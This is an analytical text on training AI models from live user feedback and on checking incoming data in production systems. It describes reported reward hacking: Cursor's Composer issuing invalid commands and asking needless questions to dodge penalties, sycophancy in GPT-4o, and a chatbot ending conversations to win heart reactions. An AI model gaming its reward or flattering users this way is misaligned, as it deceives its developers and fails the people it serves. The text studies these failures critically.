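Cursor makes an editor for programmers and updates its models much more often. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

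$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor used a more complicated version of this reward and took one and a half to two hours to release each model and collect its data. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain was mainly fewer unwanted suggestions.

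In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, a model that writes code, reads files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version. The system turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests on the result. Cursor releases the new version if there is no significant regression. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version being trained rather than an earlier one that behaves differently.

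An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no sample size, test length or margin of error with these figures. A higher share of surviving edits also does not necessarily mean more useful work. Suppose a model attempts 60 easy edits, of which 90% survive, and 40 hard ones, of which half survive, so that 74% survive overall. If the model stops attempting half of the hard edits, the share rises to 80%, but the number of surviving edits falls from 74 to 64. Composer did start to avoid risky edits at one point, but Cursor does not say whether this affected the A/B test.

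### Two gaps in Composer's reward

Cursor's Composer model uses tools by issuing commands in a set format, and sometimes a command is invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands from training, a step similar to ordinary data cleaning. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it was not penalized for discarded examples.

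Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt gets −0.6 on average, while a broken command contributes nothing. Training then makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. Because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 100%, other responses, including broken commands, become more likely even though no update directly rewards them. Cursor corrected this by keeping the broken commands as negative examples. With the rewards assumed here, a broken command would then get −1, so a genuine attempt would be better even with a small chance of success.

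Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward was based on its edits, so code it did not write could not lower its score. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward formula. Jackson and colleagues report that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

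It has not published the new formula. One possible correction is a small penalty for each question. With the rewards of 1 and −1 above, asking a question without a penalty is better than making an edit that has less than a 50% chance of success. A penalty of 0.2 would lower that threshold to 40%.

These causes are better established than those of the GPT-4o failure, because Cursor could trace each behaviour to a specific rule and change it. But only the company has seen the training records, and it does not say how it found the broken commands.

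### Whether real users expose such failures

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. The model can exploit every step from data collection to the reward formula. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live training, because real users who are trying to get work done will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. In their view, if the reward captures what users want, a higher score means a better model, and each exploit reveals a problem to fix.

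The argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both of Cursor's examples it did not. Cursor noticed the fall in editing because it chose to monitor the editing rate, and a simulation could include the same check. Cursor has since described unexpected reward hacking in simulated training as well, so such exploits can be found without live users. In that training, which was for Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from existing programs and rewarded the model for restoring them so that the programs passed their tests.

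The GPT-4o case only partly supports the argument. Real use revealed within days the flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed. But users in the A/B test liked the model, and user ratings had probably helped cause the problem. The objections became clear only after OpenAI released the update to everyone. If OpenAI had retrained the model every few hours on the same kind of ratings, the flattery could have increased before anyone decided to stop the process.

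Programmers can notice a bad answer more easily than many chatbot users because they can run the code, and they have a reason to delete it if it fails. Someone who receives flattering advice may never learn whether it was sound. The simulated customers in Kongsilp's experiments had the same difficulty when they thanked an assistant for changes it had not made.

Meta tested directly whether users reward this kind of behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the "Love" (heart) reactions that people gave to messages from the company's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a language model, varying only the weight they gave to the reward model's predictions. Each version answered at least a million messages from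 real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly, sometimes in reply to gibberish, and ended conversations unnecessarily. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often used hearts to close a conversation. Both models trained on hearts also asked only about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and counting words. If they had judged the models only by the rate of hearts in live use, which they were trying to raise, they would have favoured the one with the worst problem.

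Farewells probably explain little of the gain. Even if messages with "bye" always got twice as many hearts, the additional "bye" messages would raise the total by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the change to a more cheerful tone, with the largest increases in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The 95% confidence interval for the 28% gain is about 19% to 37%, but this calculation assumes that messages are independent. The true uncertainty is larger because one user can send many messages.

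Users can also change their behaviour in response to a model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score in an A/B test by leading users to ask for things it already does well. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of simple requests and 50% of complex ones. If simple requests rise from half of the total to 80%, its overall success rate rises from 70% to 82%, although it has not improved at either kind. A short test may also miss a real improvement, because users need time to discover what a better model can do.

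Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing when users can check the result and the company also monitors behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, and weakest when users like a bad answer.

### Other systems that learn from live use

Recommendation companies also replace simulated rewards with live ones. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, argues that direct user feedback reduces reward hacking because it reflects real preferences. In its A/B tests, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model that predicts users' responses. But the feedback signals were based on viewing duration, so the increase in watch time does not show that those signals reflect what viewers want.

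In *AgentX* (2026), software agents write changes to an industrial recommender, and live A/B tests determine whether the system keeps each change, reverses it or records it as a lesson for later attempts. The system can also reject a change that looks successful if it fails separate guardrail measures. These measures protect users only from the harms they cover, and the GPT-4o update passed its tests because none of them covered sycophancy.

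Other companies give learning a narrower task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a Meta system that adjusts the settings of an existing program for bidding in ad auctions. The system trains on logged data because mistakes in live auctions are expensive. YouTube's recommender gives more weight to logged records that its previous version was unlikely to produce, but caps that weight so that a few rare records cannot dominate. When YouTube loosened the cap, a live measure got 0.5% worse.

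Programming tools can also use live feedback without Cursor's rapid cycle. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it has improved its Copilot models in response to developer feedback. It reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters. Counting retained characters makes it harder for a model to score well with suggestions that people accept and then delete.

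OpenAI continued to train on live signals after the GPT-4o failure. The *GPT‑5 system card* describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each question. The router learns continuously from users' preferences, when they switch models, and measured correctness. In December 2025, OpenAI removed this automatic switching for free users and subscribers to a cheap plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money, while The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* stresses that people expect fast answers. Neither explanation implies that the continuous training had failed.

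### Later incidents

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete diagnosis of a minor incident in which its models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company first investigated when users complained that the model was too familiar and a safety researcher asked for the check to include creature words.

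The main clue came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers that contained them.

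The habit also spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI believes that training carried it over, and describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers containing the words became examples for later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that contained the words. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it needed an additional instruction to stop it mentioning goblins. OpenAI designed the reward itself and did not derive it from live users, but the case shows how a habit can persist after the reward that created it is removed, once a model's answers become training data.

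Live data stored for training can also be stolen. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published in November 2026, reports that an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier of training and computing services. The attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training. The records came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode.

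A few of the records contained login credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to reach other internal tools and later to place a malicious program in Cursor's extension marketplace, from which up to 5,000 users may have received it. The key gave only read access to the stored sessions, so this was theft of training data, not data poisoning.

### How far case reports can go

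A single well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and suggest how it happens. Composer's broken commands show that deleting invalid records can teach a model to produce more of them, which would be hard to predict from the model's accuracy on past data. But cases cannot show how often failures occur, because nobody knows how many similar systems ran without trouble or failed unnoticed. Four known cases imply about 40 failures if one in ten becomes public, but only about eight if half do.

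*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 incidents of misbehaving AI agents from users' public posts, 217 of them labeled "reward hacking". A language model assigned the labels, and the site describes its entries as reports rather than verified events. A rise in such reports could come from worse systems, more users or greater interest in the subject. The posts also seldom show whether the system had been learning from live data.

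Companies decide what to disclose, and they have reasons to be selective. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users had noticed the flattery. Cursor described two exploits that it had corrected, in an article that also promoted its training method. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a report on a live system should document what the learner controlled, how it reached production, its safeguards and fallbacks, and how the company measured the effects. Cursor covers the release process but leaves out its reward formula and the size of its test. OpenAI explains its decisions in detail but gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became.

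Such accounts are least likely to include failures that improve the company's own metrics. HH became a public case because its flattery was extreme enough for users to mock. To remedy this, OpenAI restored GG, which had some of the same fault.

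## Checks on incoming data: practitioner studies and engineering reports

Companies rarely publish accounts of ordinary faults such as a dirty lens or a blank column. Most of what outsiders know about these faults comes from interviews with the people who run the systems and from a few engineering papers on the checks meant to catch them.

### What practitioners report

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. All worked on applications that affect people's safety or livelihoods, such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection. The researchers asked about "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later. Forty-nine practitioners (92%) had experienced at least one, and 24 described two or more.

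The most common kind of cascade, which 29 people described, began when a model trained on clean data was used in the physical world. Dust, fingerprints or a drop of oil on a lens changed the predictions, and one practitioner warned that a model could mistake an out-of-focus image for cancer. Wind and rain moved traffic cameras until the model failed to detect violations. These cascades took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after the system had gone into use.

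For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers in fields from banking to self-driving cars. The engineers' most frequent data problem was late labels, followed by missing or corrupted data. One engineer waited at least two weeks for outcomes, so a fault might be two weeks old when it was discovered. Slow, natural drift worried the engineers surprisingly little because they retrained often, though none had a scientific procedure for choosing how often. One team started a new training run whenever the last one finished, simply because a run took three to four hours.

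Such interviews show that these faults occur, but not how often. Both teams recruited partly through professional networks, and neither watched the participants at work. The 92% is a share of people, not projects, so someone with one bad project and ten good ones counts the same as someone with only bad ones. Interviews also miss faults that nobody noticed.

Keeping a model healthy also takes more manual work than outsiders might expect. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), another interview paper, found that this stage was harder to automate than development, although the research team had expected it to be easier.

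The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected more recent opinions at three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as federal staff. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines these opinions with a review of 87 papers. Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. The NIST report is mainly about generative AI, and it does not measure how well any method works.

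### From single records to whole batches

Engineers can begin with checks that need only one record and then move on to those that compare many. In the city's air-quality network, the sequence might look like this:

| Check | Fault it can catch | Fault that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | A sensor sends "ERR" instead of a number | Two numeric columns swap places |
| Range | Humidity of 140% | A value in the wrong unit but within the limits |
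| Missing values | A third of the temperatures are blank | Software fills the blanks with zeros |
| Duplicates | A sensor resends an hour of records | The copies carry new timestamps |
| Lateness | A reading arrives six hours after the measurement | The sensor's clock is wrong |
| Agreement between sources | One of two sensors on a lamp post reads far higher | Both sensors have the same fault |
| Comparison with past batches | The share of high readings doubles overnight | A fault grows so slowly that each day resembles the last |

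Range limits must be loose enough to allow rare but real values, so they miss many errors. For example, 30 ppb of nitrogen dioxide is about 57 micrograms per cubic metre. If a station switches from ppb to micrograms per cubic metre without warning, a reading of 57 will pass any limit that allows for a badly polluted day. Tight limits need constant maintenance, and the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed said the people who knew the right values tended to leave.

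Missing values can carry information. Sambasivan and colleagues heard of a medication-tracking system for older people that stopped receiving data from one user, who turned out to have died. Filling the gap with the user's average would have hidden the death.

Late data can make a batch unrepresentative. One engineer described data from a particular region arriving more sporadically than usual. If a system closes each hour's batch after ten minutes, it will leave out much of the data from such a region, even if every record it includes is accurate.

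Some gaps in data can be found only by comparing the data with knowledge from outside the system. In India, patrollers who knew the area disputed the locations where a model predicted poachers would strike. Most past attacks had never been entered in the data, so checking the existing records could not have revealed the gap.

Large companies have automated many of these checks. As Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) explain in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, Google's data validation system compares each record with a schema, which lists expected types and loose limits. It can also measure how far a column's distribution has moved. With Amazon's Deequ, engineers write rules for each column instead. Meta had both kinds of check, but they did not reliably identify the faults that damaged its models.

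### What to do with a suspect record

A system can reject a suspect record, quarantine it, or keep it at a lower weight. Rejection suits exact duplicates, which add no information. Quarantine means storing the record outside the training data until someone examines it and finds it correct. If nobody examines it, quarantine has the same effect on the model as rejection.

Giving suspect records less weight is a compromise when they may well be real. If 100 ordinary readings average 30 ppb and five suspect ones average 80 ppb, the overall average is 32.4 ppb with the suspect readings and 30 ppb without them. Counting each suspect reading one-fifth as much as an ordinary one gives an average of 30.5 ppb. That is 0.5 ppb too high if the five readings are faults, but 1.9 ppb too low if they come from a real fire.

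The system may have to make a prediction for a suspect record even if it never learns from that record. Some of the engineers kept an older or simpler model for such cases. With this setup, a false alarm replaces a good prediction with a probably worse one.

Strict rejection can also recreate the clean training data that caused the original problems. If developers discard every blurred photograph, the model will never learn to handle blur. For this reason, a few practitioners in the study by Sambasivan and colleagues added noisy images to their training data. Cursor found with Composer's invalid commands that a model can learn to produce the records a filter removes, so operators should at least count what they discard.

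### Holding back an update at Meta

Sometimes an entire batch is bad. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a new version of the Facebook app in which the sound does not work. Every record from that version contains wrong information about whether people muted a video. The model's predictions get worse at once, and the model retrains on the faulty records. When engineers repair the sound, the predictions get worse again, because the model has adapted to the faulty data.

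Testing a new model before release may not reveal that its training data was corrupted, because the test records usually come from the same batch. At Meta, fixing a data problem also often takes longer than the interval between retrainings. The company therefore wanted a data check that could block a new model's release, but blocking too many releases would leave an outdated model running.

Meta's original alarm notified an engineer when the share of non-missing values in a column dropped by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced it, and after months of adjusting the thresholds they abandoned the method.

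Its replacement, GATE, works in four steps:

1. It summarises each column of each day's data with six statistics: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of different values, the share of the most common value, and the distance from the previous day's distribution.
2. It expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its recent average.
3. It groups columns that tend to change together and averages their results, so one fault does not set off hundreds of alarms.
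4. It compares the day with the most similar earlier days and raises an alarm if even those are very different.

The last step lets a Sunday match earlier Sundays instead of looking abnormal beside a Saturday.

Shankar and colleagues evaluated GATE on data from Instagram, which Meta owns. Its precision, the share of alarms that were justified, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. An alarm counted as justified if a model retrained on that day's data performed markedly worse. The ratio does not show how many alarms were still false. For example, an increase in precision from 20% to 42% would leave more than half of them unjustified. Meta mainly targeted precision at a setting that catches 90% of harmful batches and misses the other 10%. The definition of a justified alarm also excludes faults that do not hurt the retrained model, although the same columns may matter to another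 team.

### How large a difference is worth an alarm?

Banks and other financial companies often compare batches with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the values into categories and compare each category's share in the reference data, $p_i$, with its share in the new batch, $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose 50% of last month's pollution readings were low, 30% medium and 20% high, and today's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

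$$(-0.1)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}+0+0.1\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}\approx 0.022+0.041\approx 0.06$$

A common rule treats index values above 0.2 as a significant shift. By that rule the change is minor, although high readings have become 50% more common. If another 10% of readings move from low to high, the index reaches 0.24. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that the 0.2 threshold has no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

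A significance test asks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of readings below each possible value. With $n$ records on each side, it reports a difference at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about

$$1.36\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For a million records per side, the limit is about 0.002. The test therefore reports a change if 50.0% of last month's readings were below 20 ppb and 50.3% of today's are. In the example above, the gap is 0.1, about 50 times the limit, so this test easily detects a change that is far too small for the other method to detect.

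With so much data, almost any two days differ by more than chance, and the test does not measure whether the difference matters. PSI does not have this problem, but it is unreliable for small batches. With ten categories and 100 records on each side, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, just below the usual alarm level.

Meta also found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised too many false alarms. The company's version compared the percentiles of two distributions and used only the largest gap, so extreme values in 1% of the records could trigger an alarm without affecting the model. The Wasserstein distance, which adds up all the gaps, worked better. But estimating significance for these measures was too slow for Meta's largest datasets, some of which have hundreds of thousands of columns.

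### Alarm fatigue

Even a cautious rule produces many false alarms if a system applies it to enough columns. Suppose a check flags any column whose daily mean is more than three standard deviations from its average over the previous week. If the daily means follow a normal distribution with a known average and spread, the check flags a column by chance on about 0.3% of days. But seven days give only a rough estimate of both, which raises the rate to about 3%. In a dataset with 20,000 columns, that is about 600 false flags a day.

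People who receive many false alarms stop responding and miss the real ones. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and that "you typically ignore most alerts". In years of work, only one alert had required the engineer to get up at night. Another company assigned two people to each on-call shift because newcomers could not tell which alarms mattered. It also built a model to filter alerts based on which ones engineers had acted on before. None of the 18 engineers in the study reported that their company had solved the problem.

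A more sensitive check can therefore lead to fewer repairs. For example, if a sensitive setting catches 95% of faults but raises so many false alarms that engineers investigate only a fifth of its alerts, they will look into 19% of the faults. If a less sensitive setting catches only 70% but engineers investigate 90% of its alerts, they will look into 63%.

### Filtering training data at a steel plant

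In *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment*, Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin (2025) describe a system that scores incoming data and excludes poor data from training. They tested it at Uddeholm, a Swedish steel company, where a pump lowers the pressure in a furnace's vacuum chamber. Sensors record the pressure every tenth of a second. A model uses the first two minutes of readings to predict the lowest pressure the pump will reach in a cycle of up to 20 minutes, so staff can stop a failing cycle early.

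Each stretch of data receives a quality score between 0 and 100, which combines the number of anomalies, missing values and out-of-range values with two measures of how far the data have moved from a reference distribution. The researchers then trained the model with different minimum scores.

A minimum of 25 gave the best predictions. Higher minimums made them worse, and a minimum of 90, which excluded about 47% of the data, clearly harmed the model. Bayram and colleagues attribute this to the loss of useful information. The two measures of distance from the reference may have contributed, because they also penalise accurate data from new operating conditions. The system limits this problem by updating its reference after it detects drift.

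The paper reports a 12% improvement in performance over a fixed model that had neither quality checks nor updates, so the figure does not show how much the filter contributed. The reported correlation of 0.82 between data quality and the model's average error is also puzzling because, taken literally, it would mean that larger errors accompanied better data.

The gain in speed is easier to interpret. Calculating every quality score directly took a total of 802 seconds of processing. When a second model estimated the scores and drift alarms triggered the updates, processing took between 147 and 193 seconds without any filtering. Bayram and colleagues consider Google's system less suitable for such time-critical work because it validates data in batches. The model that estimates quality can also become outdated, so their system retrains it along with the model that predicts pressure.

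### Stand-in signals while labels are pending

Data can pass every check while the model's predictions get worse. Until the labels arrive, operators have to rely on indirect signs. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* lists seven kinds, illustrated here with payment fraud:

| Signal | Possible sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model's scores | Fraud scores rise across all payments | Fraudsters imitate payments with low scores |
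| The inputs | More payments come from new countries | The inputs look the same but now mean something else |
| The model's confidence | More scores lie close to 50% | The model is confident and wrong |
| Disagreement between models | A second model begins to give other answers | Both models learned from the same bad data |
| Daily operations | Staff overrule more decisions | A new company policy has the same effect |
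| Early outcomes | Many customers dispute payments in the first week | Customers have started to report fraud sooner |
| Approximate labels | A set of fixed rules flags more accepted payments | Fraudsters learn to avoid the rules |

Early outcome counts need a correction for the reports still to come. If 40% of fraud reports usually arrive in the first week, 80 reports in that week suggest a final total of 200. If a new button in the bank's app makes reporting easier and 60% now arrive in the first week, the same amount of fraud produces 120 early reports, and a correction that still assumes 40% wrongly raises the estimate to 300.

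The paper tests the first three signals on 590,540 online transactions from six months. A simple model learned from the first 30 days, and the experiment altered the data in each of the following five 30-day periods. The signals detected the change in all five periods when it affected the inputs, whether or not the labels changed as well. When only the labels changed, the signals detected nothing in any period. None of the three uses labels, so their values were necessarily identical to those without the change, even though relabelling had cut the recorded fraud rate from 3.4% to 0.2% by the end.

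The paper's perfect detection of input changes depends on a comparison that a real operator cannot make. The paper combines the signals with the age and number of the available labels into a score from 0 to 1. It counts a change as detected if the score differs by more than 0.05 from its value for the same period without the change. In the first period, noise in three inputs lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.65. Even without added noise, the score fell to 0.61 a month later, mostly because the labels had become older and scarcer.

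In a separate simulation with no drift, the score fell below 0.5, the paper's cutoff for insufficient evidence, after about 32 days. That figure depends heavily on the paper's assumption that the freshness of the evidence halves about every 35 days, so it is not a general deadline for obtaining new labels.

The paper recommends regular checks against true outcomes because no proxy signal covers every kind of drift. Where experts can determine outcomes early, a small random sample may be enough to reveal a large failure. If a model is normally wrong in 10% of cases, a sample of 200 measures its error rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A rise to 20% would stand out, but an apparent rise to 12% could easily be chance.

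## Structured collection with metadata

Metadata is structured information about how, when, where and with what equipment a system produced a record. No test on the readings alone can distinguish a sensor fault from an equal change in the air, so operators need other information. Much of it is easy to save when a record arrives and hard to reconstruct later.

### One complete record

The table completes the record from the start of the air-quality example. There, the model used data from a sensor beside a reference station to predict 31 ppb, and the station later reported 27 ppb.

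| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source and instrument | Sensor 412, serial number 88317 | Which device was it, and which others come from the same batch? |
| Values and units | 0.412 volts, 8.5 °C, 71% relative humidity | What did the instrument output before any conversion? |
| Last calibration | 12 January 2026 | How long has it had to drift? |
| Software version | 3.2 | Did new software arrive just before the values changed? |
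| Event time | 3 March 2026, 09:00:00 | When did the sensor take the reading? |
| Arrival time | 3 March 2026, 09:00:04 | When could the model first use it? |
| Location | Harbour Street, 3 metres up, beside station 2 | Which air does it describe? |
| Quality flag | 1 (pass), with the name of the flag scheme | Which checks did it pass? |
| Processing steps | Range check 1.4, humidity correction 2.0 | What has software done to the values? |
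| Model version and output | Model of 2 March, 31 ppb | Which model made the prediction? |
| Earlier influence | Map did not mark the street as dirty at 08:00 | Could a prediction have changed the traffic? |
| Label, source and date | 27 ppb, station 2, received 4 March | Who supplied the true value, and when? |

Storing the original voltage lets the city recalculate the concentration if the calibration model turns out to be wrong. The label arrives a day after the reading, so the system adds it to the record with the label's source and date and leaves the earlier fields unchanged.

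People make mistakes when they copy serial numbers, firmware revisions and manufacture dates by hand. Argo (2022), an international programme that measures the oceans with drifting floats, recommends that manufacturers supply these details in a machine-readable file.

### A rise in only some of the sensors

One morning the network's average is 1 ppb higher than the day before. The operators group the readings by software version and find that the 200 sensors updated to version 3.2 overnight read 5 ppb higher, while readings from the 800 sensors still on version 3.1 have not changed. The updated sensors account for the whole rise, since 200 × 5 / 1,000 = 1.

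Pollution does not depend on a sensor's software, so a difference between groups of sensors running different software points to a measurement fault. Comparing the groups also cancels out the effects of citywide weather changes. If each reading has independent noise of 10 ppb, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of only about 0.8 ppb after one hour.

Location could still explain the difference. If technicians updated one district first and roadworks began there the same night, the air may have changed. The operators can check this against the reference stations. If the software is at fault, the gap between an updated sensor and its station should jump by 5 ppb at the update, while the gap at the other stations stays the same. If the station's measurement also rises by 5 ppb, the air has changed.

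Comparing the sensors with the stations also shows which version is right. If version 3.2 corrected an old error, the updated sensors would agree with the stations better than before.

If 200 of the 1,000 sensors are updated at random, there is an 11% chance that none of the ten beside stations has the new version. If none does, the operators could take a calibrated instrument to some updated sensors, or reinstall version 3.1 on a random half of them and see whether their readings fall. If they find a difference after trying many groupings, they should also confirm it, because at the usual 5% level, one in 20 metadata fields that have no effect will appear to matter by chance.

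### A false cooling of the oceans

A 2006 paper reported that the upper ocean had cooled rapidly between 2003 and 2005. *Correction to "Recent cooling of the upper ocean"* (Willis, Lyman and colleagues, 2007) attributed most of the reported cooling to two instrument biases. The original analysis included a careful estimate of the error from measuring only some parts of the ocean, but no check for differences between types of instrument.

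Willis, Lyman and colleagues (2008), in *In Situ Data Biases and Recent Ocean Heat Content Variability*, trace one bias to Argo floats built at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. Nearly all of the institution's 287 floats with one make of sensor, and about 188 with another, paired temperatures with the wrong pressures. Most of the errors placed cold, deep water too near the surface. Between 400 and 700 metres, the affected profiles were on average more than 0.5 °C too cold. Floats from other builders in the same region showed no such cold bias. Wong, in *Argo data 1999–2019*, attributes the fault to an averaging error in the floats' firmware.

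The affected floats supplied about 8% of Argo's profiles. Leaving them out reduced the apparent cooling between 2003 and 2006 from $77\times10^{21}$ to $41\times10^{21}$ joules.

Much of the rest came from a change in the mix of instruments. Older disposable probes estimate their depth from the time since they entered the water, and on average they placed temperatures about 2% too deep, which made the ocean look too warm. As Argo grew, these probes supplied a smaller share of the data, so the average fell. Similarly, if one type of sensor reads 1 ppb too high and its share of a network drops from 80% to 20%, the average falls by 0.6 ppb even though neither the air nor any sensor has changed. Using only the sound Argo floats, Willis and colleagues found a change of $(-4\pm18)\times10^{21}$ joules.

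### Quality flags in ocean monitoring

The US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS) has a mature set of rules for checking live data. Its QARTOD project began in 2003, and IOOS now lists manuals for 13 kinds of measurement, from waves to dissolved oxygen, plus one for quality flags. Its *Manual for Real-Time Quality Control of In-situ Temperature and Salinity Data* (2020) sets out 13 tests. Operators choose their own limits, so the settings below are examples.

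| Test | Result that triggers a flag |
|---|---|
| **Required** | |
| Gap | No data within an hour: fail |
| Syntax | Message does not have the expected 128 characters: fail |
| Location | Impossible coordinates: fail. A move of over 20 km between reports: suspect |
| Gross range | Outside the sensor's span: fail. Outside the operator's limits: suspect |
| Climatology | Outside the seasonal range, such as 12–18 °C in spring: suspect |
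| **Strongly recommended** | |
| Spike | Over 3 °C from the mean of the readings before and after: suspect. Over 8 °C: fail |
| Rate of change | A step of over three standard deviations of the last 25 hours: suspect |
| Flat line | Three equal readings in a row: suspect. Five: fail |
| **Suggested** | |
| Multi-variate | Temperature jumps but salinity does not: suspect |
| Attenuated signal | Variation below 0.5 °C in 12 hours: suspect. Below 0.1 °C: fail |
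| Neighbour | A nearby sensor does not show the same jump: suspect |
| Temperature–salinity curve | Salinity is unusual for the temperature: suspect or fail |
| Density inversion | Density does not increase with depth: fail |

Each test produces a flag: 1 for pass, 2 for not evaluated, 3 for "suspect or of high interest", 4 for fail and 9 for missing data. IOOS's *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags* (2020) recommends adding a primary flag that repeats the worst result. It discourages using flag 2, because the project's first rule is that every observation must come with a description of its quality.

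Flag 3 keeps unusual readings available for a person to inspect. The manual gives the example of a summer thunderstorm that pushes wind speeds outside the expected range. Automatic deletion would remove the most important data about the storm.

These flags can come too late to keep bad readings out of a system that learns continuously. Suppose three successive temperatures are 14.0, 23.0 and 14.4 °C. The second fails the spike test because it is 8.8 °C above the average of the other two, but the test cannot run until the third arrives. An online learner that updates immediately has already used the bad value by then. When a sensor gets stuck, its first two identical readings pass the flat-line test and keep their passing flags, because IOOS does not change real-time flags afterwards. Later checks produce a second set of flags, so the first set still records what operators knew at the time.

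The temperature manual says that automated real-time tests most likely cannot detect slow sensor drift. The neighbour test could help, but water only a few hundred metres away may be very different. For this reason Argo adds a slower stage, where specialists compare each float's salinity with measurements from ships and other reliable floats. Wong, Gilson and Cabanes report in *Argo salinity* that the results usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurement. Argo stores the adjusted value, its flag and its estimated error beside the raw value, so others can check or redo the adjustment.

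Quality flag numbers mean little without the name of the scheme. In QARTOD, 2 means that nobody has evaluated the data, but in Argo it means "probably good data". A program that merged data from both schemes without converting the flags would treat unchecked readings as probably good, or probably good readings as unchecked.

### Event time and arrival time

A sensor that loses its connection at nine in the morning may store its readings and send them at three in the afternoon. If the system sorts records by arrival time, it will compare the sensor's morning voltages with the reference station's afternoon values.

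*Streaming Analytics*, part of the documentation for the stream-processing program Apache Flink, distinguishes event time (when something happened), ingestion time (when the program received the record), and processing time (when the program handled it). Sorting by processing time is fast, but the result depends on when the calculation runs, so replaying the same records later can give a different answer.

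Sorting by event time requires a rule for when to stop waiting for delayed records. Flink uses watermarks, markers of the time up to which the data are probably complete. A simple rule sets the watermark by subtracting a fixed delay from the latest event time received. With a delay of ten minutes, a record stamped 10:10 moves the watermark to 10:00, and the system calculates the average for the hour from 9:00 to 10:00. A record stamped 9:40 that arrives after that is late.

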